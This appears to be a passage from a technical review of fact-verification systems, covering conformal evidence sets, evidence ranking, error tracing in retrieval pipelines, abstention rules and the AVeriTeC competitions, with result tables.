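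2. Sort the *n* recorded scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose an error level *α* and calculate *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Use the *k*th lowest score as the threshold. For a new claim, show every passage whose score is no higher.

The builder repeats this with refuting passages to get a second threshold, because verifiers often score the two kinds of evidence differently.

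With 19 calibration claims and an error level of 10%, *k* is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th lowest score. With eight claims, *k* is 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9. There is no ninth score, so the threshold is infinite and CES has to show every passage. The minimum is nine claims at an error level of 10% and 19 at 5%. These minimums apply to each side separately, so a builder with thousands of supported claims could still have too few refuted ones.

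#### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes that the new claim is exchangeable with the calibration claims, meaning that every order of the claims is equally likely. Drawing them all at random from the same source would ensure this.

The 19 calibration claims and the new one make 20 claims, each with a lowest score among its truly supporting passages. If the claims are exchangeable, the new claim's lowest score is equally likely to be in any of the 20 positions, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18. In that case, at most 17 calibration scores are below it, so it can't be above the threshold, which is the 18th lowest calibration score. The new claim's lowest-scoring supporting passage is then in the set. Ties can only make this more likely.

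The argument holds even with a bad verifier, because a bad verifier also gives poor scores to the calibration passages, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger. For a claim with evidence on both sides, each set can miss with probability *α*, so both succeed with probability at least 1 − 2*α*.

#### Results on VitaminC and FEVER

VitaminC is a natural test because the same claim can have supporting and refuting passages from different versions of a Wikipedia page. For example, one claim is that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on 10 February 2020. One version of the page gives 40,625 and another gives 40,627, and CES put each passage in the right set.

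Jenkins and Cardei calibrated CES on 2,000 VitaminC claims and tested it on 2,000 others, adding six distractors to each claim's passages. They repeated this with FEVER, using 1,500 claims for calibration and another 1,500 for testing. The inclusion rate is how often a set contained at least one correct passage, counting only cases where a correct passage was available.

| Target | VitaminC, support | VitaminC, refutation | FEVER, support | FEVER, refutation | Average passages in the support set, VitaminC |
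|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.6% | 96.0% | 91.4% | 90.2% | 4.87 |
| 90% | 92.1% | 92.9% | 83.3% | 81.5% | 3.26 |
| 80% | 83.0% | 85.4% | 74.7% | 67.3% | 2.03 |

On VitaminC, CES met every target. A simpler rule, which shows only the strongest passage from either side and nothing if no score reaches 0.5, included real support 64.5% of the time. A fixed threshold chosen by looking at the test answers did as well as CES with slightly fewer passages, so CES's advantage is finding a suitable threshold without seeing those answers.

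On FEVER, CES missed every target, by as much as 12.7 points for refutation at the 80% level. This was probably because the calibration and test claims weren't exchangeable. Jenkins and Cardei took the claims in the dataset's order, so the two groups concerned different Wikipedia pages. Shuffling raised the inclusion rate at the 90% level to 88.6% for support but only 83.6% for refutation. A completely random split should have met the target on average, so the two groups probably still differed.

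Changing the retriever can also break the guarantee. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to filter retrieved text in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, and they warn that exchangeability depends on how the retriever is set up. A builder should therefore recalibrate after changing the retriever or the documents.

#### Why the verdict has no guarantee

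CES also gives a verdict. If only one set contains passages, CES chooses that side. If both do, it chooses the side with the higher top score, and if neither does, it abstains. The proof does not cover whether this verdict is correct.

On VitaminC, CES had to show every passage with a support probability of at least 0.082 to include real support 90% of the time. That threshold is reasonable for a list that a person will read, but a passage with a 10% chance of supporting a claim is not enough to call the claim Supported. On average, fewer than half of the passages in the support sets actually supported the claim.

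With a weaker verifier, the inclusion rate for support on VitaminC was still 87.7%, but the average set grew from 3.26 passages to 6.71 and verdict accuracy fell from 89.8% to 51.6%. Nearly all the claims in that accuracy test were Supported, so FEVER is a fairer test of the verdicts. CES got 80.2% of verdicts right on FEVER, about the same as the 80.5% for the simpler rule of showing only one passage.

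The guarantee also assumes that the retriever found the evidence. In a small live test, a search program retrieved eight passages for each of 60 questions, and Qwen2.5-7B wrote answers that split into 194 claims. CES included real support for 17 of the 18 claims that had any. It abstained on none of the 142 claims for which the retrieved passages contained no evidence on either side. With thresholds as low as VitaminC's, at least one of eight passages will nearly always pass. Most of these 142 claims were remarks about missing context, which may have caused verifier errors, but CES can't be relied on to recognise Insufficient claims.

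Multi-hop claims, which need evidence from several passages, are another weak point for CES because it scores each passage alone and guarantees only one supporting passage. A stricter version uses the highest score in the first step to try to include every supporting passage. At the 90% level on VitaminC, this raised the share of sets with every supporting passage from 45.7% to 91.6%, but the average set grew to 8.31 passages.

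It is sensible to use CES to choose what a reviewer sees, and a separate calibrated verifier to decide whether to answer. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies the same kind of calibration to the claims in an answer and removes those with weak support. Stricter settings leave more answers fully supported, but the builder has to weigh this against the claims removed and the questions left unanswered.

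### Putting the decisive passages first

A reader can stop as soon as the evidence settles the claim, so the order of the passages matters as well as the choice. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* proposes ranking all the candidate sentences so that a sufficient group appears as early as possible. If the reader has to go through *r* sentences and the best possible order would need *m*, the score is

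1 / (*r* − *m* + 1)

Two sentences are enough to refute the claim that the album *Telos* was by a band formed in New York City. One names the band, Forevermore, and the other gives Indianapolis as the place where it formed. If a redundant sentence comes between them, the reader has to read three sentences instead of two, and the score is 0.5.

Ranking sentences one at a time by similarity to the claim tends to put near-duplicates together. The better method is to have a language model choose the most useful sentence, then the sentence that adds most to it, and so on. On 1,000 claims, GPT-4o averaged 0.75 with this method, up from 0.69 when it ranked all the sentences at once. The score was 0.94 when one sentence was enough but 0.51 when the claim needed three or more. On half of the claims, the reasoning model o3 scored 0.88, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o.

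In a user study, five people with a background in computer science checked 100 claims. For some claims, they read ranked sentences one by one and stopped when they were ready to decide. For others, they saw a fixed set of sentences selected by a language model.

| | Ranked sentences | Fixed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong decisions | 1% | 3% |
| Couldn't decide | 5% | 23% |
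| Average sentences read | 2.48 | 3.85 |

Most of the difference in correct decisions came from people who couldn't decide. People given the fixed selection couldn't ask for more evidence, so part of the advantage probably came from having all the evidence available. The shorter reading time was due to the ranking, since people read on average only 0.60 sentences more than the minimum.

The benchmark left out FEVER's claims without enough evidence, so the study doesn't show how people behave when no sentence settles the claim. They might read the whole list, or give up early and miss something. A system that has labelled the claim Insufficient could show that verdict at the top and identify the missing fact, so readers don't search for a passage that isn't there.

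## Finding where a working system goes wrong

A wrong verdict can start in any part of a system. Suppose a system labels the Acme claim Insufficient, although its documents show that the founder was born in France. The retriever may have missed the passage about Alder's location, or the verifier may have had all three passages and failed to connect them. Checking whether the verifier received the location passage shows which part to fix, and changing the other part won't correct the verdict.

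### Following the evidence through the system

Pavlíček and colleagues separate these faults by following the evidence from the collection to the final verdict. For any wrong verdict, a builder can ask these questions in order and stop at the first "no":

1. Does the collection contain passages that settle the claim?
2. Did the search return them?
3. Did the system pass them to the judge? In the system that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, a search returned up to 40 passages, but the judge usually read no more than eight.
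4. Did the judge choose the right label?
5. Did that label survive the rules that the system applied afterwards?

To find where a system goes wrong, it has to save the search results, the passages it gave the judge, the judge's full reply and the final verdict. Someone also has to mark which passages would settle the claim, as annotators do for public datasets.

Several different sets of passages may each be enough. If 𝒜 is the list of those sets and *P* is what the judge received, the evidence was complete if

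∃*A* ∈ 𝒜 : *A* ⊆ *P*

For the Acme claim, the three passages together are one such set. A single passage that calls Mira "Acme's French-born founder" might be another. A set with only two of the three passages doesn't count.

The first "no" shows where the marked evidence went missing, but that loss may not have caused the wrong verdict, since other passages may have been enough. A builder can test this by adding the missing passages by hand and running the judge again. If the verdict is still wrong, there is another fault later in the system.

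### The same claims with an easy search and a hard one

Pavlíček and colleagues applied this method to 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 100 from AVeriTeC, and 93 from FEVER 2.0, which contains claims written to cause errors in fact-checking systems. The judge, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, checked every claim twice, first against a small store of evidence that annotators had marked and then against a full collection.

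The small stores held 46 passages for FEVER and 52 for FEVER 2.0, while each AVeriTeC claim had its own store of one to ten annotated questions and answers. The full collections were all of Wikipedia, cut into 20.8 million passages, and, for the AVeriTeC claims, archived web pages with 55 million passages. A single search combined word matching with vector similarity. In the small stores, it gave the judge complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, so nearly all the errors had to come from later steps.

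| | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, FEVER | 81.0% | 62.0% |
| Accuracy, FEVER 2.0 | 74.2% | 57.0% |
| Accuracy, AVeriTeC | 65.0% | 36.0% |

The next table sorts the errors on those 228 claims by the first thing that went wrong.

| First fault | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection, but not in the search results | 0 | 28 |
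| In the search results, but not passed to the judge | 2 | 3 |
| The run failed, for example because of an unreadable reply | 4 | 2 |
| Complete evidence passed to the judge, wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

All 37 claims in the first row are from AVeriTeC, where archived copies of some cited pages were missing. The system was still right on 23 of the 60 claims with a cited page missing. The last figure for the full collections is also less certain than the 56 beside it, because for AVeriTeC it counts evidence as complete if the judge received any passage from every cited page, even if it was the wrong one.

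### Complete evidence and no verdict

The most common error in the small stores was labeling a claim Insufficient when the reference label was Supported or Refuted. This happened with 34 claims, and the judge had complete evidence for 33 of them. A team that saw only the final verdicts would probably have tried to improve the search.

In 15 of the 33 cases, the judge itself answered "not enough information". Pavlíček and colleagues used Claude to sort these cases by cause, without an independent human check, so the categories are tentative. Most involve disagreement about what counts as proof, such as whether a story's satirical origin refutes it. In two others, the claim used "started living" to mean "was born", and the judge didn't accept the paraphrase.

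The judge was arguably right in at least three of the 15 cases. In one, the evidence described benzodiazepines as a class of drugs, and the reference label was Refuted for the claim that there is a music genre of that name. A word can name both, so Insufficient is the better label under the rules used here. The other two involve the film that could be both science fiction and horror, and a novel that might share its name with a bar.

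In the other 18 cases, the judge had given a different verdict and the system's own rules changed it to Insufficient.

### Rules that overturn the judge

The system checked each verdict against four rules meant to stop it from asserting anything it couldn't trace to a passage. It changed any verdict that failed a rule to "not enough information". The table covers all 293 claims in the small stores.

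| Rule | Verdicts overturned | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance: at least one passage must point the same way as the verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or more | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage: for Supported, the judge must report that the evidence covers the whole claim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict: the judge must answer "conflicting" if passages point both ways, and only then | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
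| Attribution: if the claim reports what someone said, the passages must establish who said it, what they said and when | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

Together, the rules removed ten correct verdicts and added five. Nearly all the damage was on AVeriTeC, where they reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65, one fewer than always answering Refuted would have given.

The attribution rule did the most harm, partly because words from a list of reporting verbs triggered it. It applied to "35% of revenue goes to states" because the program mistook "states" for a verb. It also applied to a claim that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared" by 11 March 2020. The judge had correctly refuted this claim using a passage about the lack of confirmed cases on that date, but the rule discarded the refutation.

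The stance rule can fail on multi-hop claims because it requires a single passage to support the whole claim. In two cases, a pair of passages supported the claim together. The judge correctly marked each passage as partial support, so neither satisfied the rule. The Acme claim would fail the same way, since none of its three passages supports it alone.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, tested a more elaborate system called a Tribunal. Two model roles quote evidence for or against a claim, an auditor model judges each quotation, and a program derives the verdict. One claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, while the figures in the evidence were 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. The auditor accepted these figures as refuting the claim. But the system withheld its verdict because one rule required the claim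 to state the period of any numerical comparison, and this claim gave none.

Accuracy alone may be the wrong reason to drop a rule, because it counts an abstention as no better than a wrong verdict. The attribution rule overturned ten verdicts, of which seven were right and three wrong. Keeping the rule means ten abstentions instead of three wrong verdicts, so it is worth keeping if a wrong verdict is more than about 3.3 times as bad as an abstention. For the stance rule, which overturned three right verdicts and six wrong ones, the threshold is 1.5. These samples are tiny, but a medical system might reasonably keep both rules, although it should still fix the list of verbs.

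### Replies that contradict themselves

The stance rule also caught a verdict that contradicted the judge's own reasoning. One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The judge had a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions. It marked the sentence as refuting the claim and concluded in its reasoning that the claim was refuted, but gave the verdict "supported". Because no passage supported the claim, the rule changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

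This happened with five of the 33 claims, and in all five the passages the judge had marked pointed to the reference label. In a separate comparison of ten judges, eight gave contradictory replies, 27 in all, and the marked passages pointed to the reference label in 19. Automatically taking the verdict from the marked passages would therefore replace some wrong verdicts with other wrong ones. Running the judge again or sending the contradictory reply to a person seems safer.

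More capable judges can also give a verdict that ignores part of their own analysis. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four judges 150 AVeriTeC claims and the annotators' conflicting evidence about each one. Xu instructed the judges not to reduce a conflict to one side and included three worked examples in the prompt, but they still answered Supported or Refuted for 21–48% of the claims.

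Xu then asked the judges, in a new conversation, whether the same evidence contained material on both sides. This test was reliable enough to interpret for two of them. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had earlier chosen one side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. In another test, the judges listed the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. When Claude Sonnet 5 chose a side on a conflicting claim, its list included evidence for the other side in 23 of 33 cases. A builder can therefore detect many of these errors by asking about conflict in a separate call. More searching wouldn't help, because the judge already has evidence for both sides.

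### Whether a different judge would help

Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten judges from eight model families the same passages for all 293 claims. Depending on the judge, the systems wrongly withheld a verdict on between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims labelled Supported or Refuted. Across the ten judges, there were 476 of these abstentions, of which 391 came from the judges and 85 from the rules.

Larger models weren't reliably better. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained least often, while the Qwen models with 27 and 122 billion parameters abstained 37 and 28 times. At least seven of the ten judges abstained on the same 26 claims. Those claims may be hard, or the passages may have been inadequate. The researchers can't tell which, because they didn't check whether the evidence in this test was complete. The effect of the rules also varied between judges, from a net gain of four correct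 verdicts to a net loss of 15.

The follow-up study gives cleaner evidence about judging, since it involved no search. Every judge received the annotators' evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims, mixed with passages from other claims. These are the numbers of correct verdicts:

| Judge | Supported, of 105 | Refuted, of 105 | Insufficient, of 45 | Conflicting, of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 72 | 74 | 33 | 7 |
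| Qwen 3.5 27B | 44 | 73 | 38 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 76 | 36 | 1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 19 | 38 | 42 | 0 |

The three larger judges found more of the insufficient claims mainly because they labelled more claims "Insufficient". Qwen 27B gave 151 claims this label and was right 25% of the time, while Qwen 9B gave it to 93 and was right 35% of the time.

One claim named two men who got eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence gave the crime and the sentences but not the men's names. Qwen 9B accepted the claim and Qwen 27B didn't. The annotators had labelled it Supported, but the prompt required evidence for the whole claim, so the larger model arguably followed its instructions better. Pavlíček and colleagues had developed the prompt with the 9B model and switched off reasoning for every judge, so the larger models might do better with a different setup.

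### Decisive verdicts from related pages

The 9B judge looked good at recognising missing evidence only when it searched the small stores. With those, it was right on 24 of the 34 FEVER claims labelled Insufficient and 25 of the 31 from FEVER 2.0. When it searched all of Wikipedia, those numbers fell to 6 and 8. Of its 51 errors with Wikipedia, 48 were Supported or Refuted verdicts and three were failed runs.

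The total number of correct verdicts on the Wikipedia claims that had evidence stayed at 101 of 128. Almost all the loss of accuracy on FEVER and FEVER 2.0 therefore came from claims labelled Insufficient.

This weakness was hard to see with the small stores because, for 39 of the 65 insufficient claims, they contained nothing about the subject. The judge got only one of those 39 wrong. For the other 26, the stores contained sentences that annotators had marked for a related claim, and the judge got 15 wrong. It often treated passages on the right topic as decisive even when they were insufficient. Training on related but insufficient passages is the obvious remedy, though Pavlíček and colleagues didn't test it.

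The result held on 714 claims that the researchers had not used before. With full Wikipedia, the judge was right on 67 of the 238 claims labelled Insufficient, or 28%.

#### When the reference label may be wrong

Some of the verdicts counted as errors here could be correct. FEVER's annotators usually spent only a few minutes on each claim, so a search through 20.8 million passages might find a page they missed. Nobody has checked the 48 decisive verdicts by hand.

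Mistaken labels probably don't explain the whole drop. The judge made 35 more errors on the 65 claims with the full collection than with the small stores, so more than half of the labels would have to be wrong to explain it all. Thorne and colleagues found only a few wrong labels in their own check of FEVER, although their sample wasn't limited to NotEnoughInfo.

Another result from the follow-up study suggests that both explanations apply to some claims. The researchers replaced all the annotators' evidence with passages written for other claims on similar topics. Qwen 9B still gave a decisive verdict on 43 of 300 claims, 27 of which matched the reference label. Qwen 27B did so on 21, of which 17 matched. Either some of the passages did bear on the claims or the answers came from the models' training.

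Other decisive verdicts had no real basis. One of the unrelated passages retrieved for the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals traced a different story to a prank website called React 365. A Tribunal with Qwen 9B as its auditor treated this as evidence that the vegan claim was a prank and labelled the claim Refuted.

To separate these cases, two people should read the passages that the judge cited, without seeing its verdict or the reference label. If they agree that the passages settle the claim, the reference label needs correcting, though the judge's verdict may not match the corrected label either. If they agree that the passages don't settle it, the judge was wrong to treat them as sufficient. Either way, the builder should label the passages that were retrieved instead of copying a label made for a different search.

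### Why more searching brought no clear gain

Pavlíček and colleagues also tested whether more searching would recover the accuracy lost with the full collections. These are the main results:

| Procedure | How it would check the Acme claim | Model calls per claim | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | Search for the claim itself | 1.0–1.1 | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% |
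| Single search, run again | The same | About 1 | 66.0% | 51.6% | 38.0% |
| Gate | Read the passages, then search for the country Alder is in | 2.3–2.7 | 65.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% |
| Question list | Plan up to three questions and search for each | 4.6 | 63.0% | 57.0% | 37.0% |
| Search agent | Choose each search and the passages to pass on | 7.7–10.9 | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% |

The second row shows that the other differences mean little. The judge received identical requests for 292 of the 293 claims in the two single-search runs, but 32 verdicts changed, even though the settings should have made the output repeatable. The researchers suspect the way the server reused earlier computations, but they didn't establish the cause. On FEVER and FEVER 2.0, rerunning the single search produced the same accuracy as the agent.

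In a full rerun without reloading the model between calls, the gate gained 1.0, 4.3 and 1.0 points. Only the FEVER 2.0 gain was clearly above zero, and it came from four claims. On the 714 new claims, the agent scored 54.2% and the single search 55.7%, again too close to tell which was better.

The first search left limited room for improvement on Wikipedia, because it had already delivered complete evidence for 109 of the 128 claims that had any. The agent did worse by this measure. It found complete evidence for 98 claims but passed it to the judge for only 85, which is a failure at the third question in the procedure.

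Extra searching could still be useful despite these results. The search tests used one 9-billion-parameter model, and a larger one might write better queries. Follow-up searches are most useful for claims that need several passages, and few FEVER claims do. The researchers also used all 293 main claims while developing the system, which could have affected the scores and the comparisons.

### The AVeriTeC competitions

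Two public competitions used AVeriTeC claims. The second produced the very low scores, mentioned earlier, on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, break the results down by label. These are the scores for the top three systems and the average for all seven:

| System | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflicting |
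|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU AIC, the winner | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| HUMANE | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yellow Flash | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

A system earned credit for a claim only if its label was right and it had found more than half of the facts in the annotators' evidence. The scores therefore measure both search and judgement, and even Supported claims averaged only 0.22. The organisers searched the web for evidence on 20 claims. They found complete evidence for six when they searched with the claim alone, and for 16 when they used questions written by annotators. A system could also lose credit if it found good evidence that the annotators hadn't used.

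The two difficult labels were also rare. Of the 1,000 test claims, about 42 were labelled "not enough evidence" and 17 "conflicting", so a score of 0.06 on "conflicting" means one correct claim. Some teams never used these labels. Leaving them out was sensible in a competition where 72% of the claims were Refuted, but it would be a bad design for a system that has to abstain when evidence is insufficient. One team, EFC, assigned both labels using only text similarity and scored zero on each.

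*SANCTUARY* (Dharamvaram and Hakak, 2025) describes the Yellow Flash system and reports F1 scores that don't depend on matching the annotators' evidence. On 100 development claims with balanced labels, the system scored 0.222 for "not enough evidence" and 0.429 for "conflicting", compared with about 0.65 for each of the other two labels. It was therefore poor at recognising insufficient evidence, but not as poor as its official score of 0.02 suggests. The system's first step may have contributed, because a model guessed a label to help it write search queries, and Dharamvaram and Hakak left "not enough evidence" out of the choices so that the system would always look for something.

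The organisers' human evaluation is more informative for RAG because people judged the passages the systems had retrieved. Judging by its percentages, people found the evidence insufficient in 37 cases. The systems had answered Supported or Refuted in 26 of these cases (70%).

The second competition limited systems to one graphics processor and an average of one minute per claim, so none of these results shows what the best models could do. Xu found that, when given the annotators' evidence, GPT-5.6 Terra gave a decisive verdict on only 3 of 35 claims with insufficient evidence, while gpt-oss-120b did so on 10.

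Scores from different years aren't comparable either. The winner of the first competition scored 63%, according to Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, and the winner of the second scored 33%. The organisers had changed the claims, the computing limits and the way they compared evidence in between. The next competition used claims with images, and Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, report a winning score of 55%, with a lower threshold for the evidence. Only 8% of its test claims had either of the two difficult labels, so the overall score is again a poor measure of how well systems handle them.

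### A table for diagnosing errors

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The system answers Insufficient, and no search finds the fact | The collection doesn't contain it | Have a person look for the fact using exact names and dates |
| The fact is in the collection but not in the search results | The query lacks a name that appears only in another passage | Search for the missing link, such as "Alder country" |
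| The fact is in the search results, but the judge didn't receive it | The ranking or a length limit removed it | Add the passage by hand and run the judge again |
| The judge has complete evidence and answers Insufficient | It applies a stricter standard of proof, or misses a step | Have two people label the same passages, then compare the judge's reasons with the labelling rules |
| The judge's verdict was right, but the final verdict is wrong | A later rule overturned it | Save both verdicts and count the right and wrong ones that each rule removes |
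| The label contradicts the passages that the judge marked | The judge made an error when filling in its reply | Compare the two automatically and rerun any reply where they disagree |
| The judge picks one side when the sources disagree | It noticed the conflict but didn't use it in the verdict | Ask in a separate call whether there is evidence on both sides |
| The judge gives a decisive verdict on a claim labelled Insufficient | It read too much into a related passage, or the label is wrong | Have two people read the cited passages without seeing either label |
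| The verdict stays the same without the decisive passages | The model is using its memory, or the remaining text is enough | Replace the evidence with related passages from other claims |
| Insufficient claims score well in testing but badly in use | The test passages were mostly off topic | Test again with passages from the full collection |
| A change to the system moves accuracy by a few points | Verdicts vary between identical runs | Run the old version twice and compare the difference |
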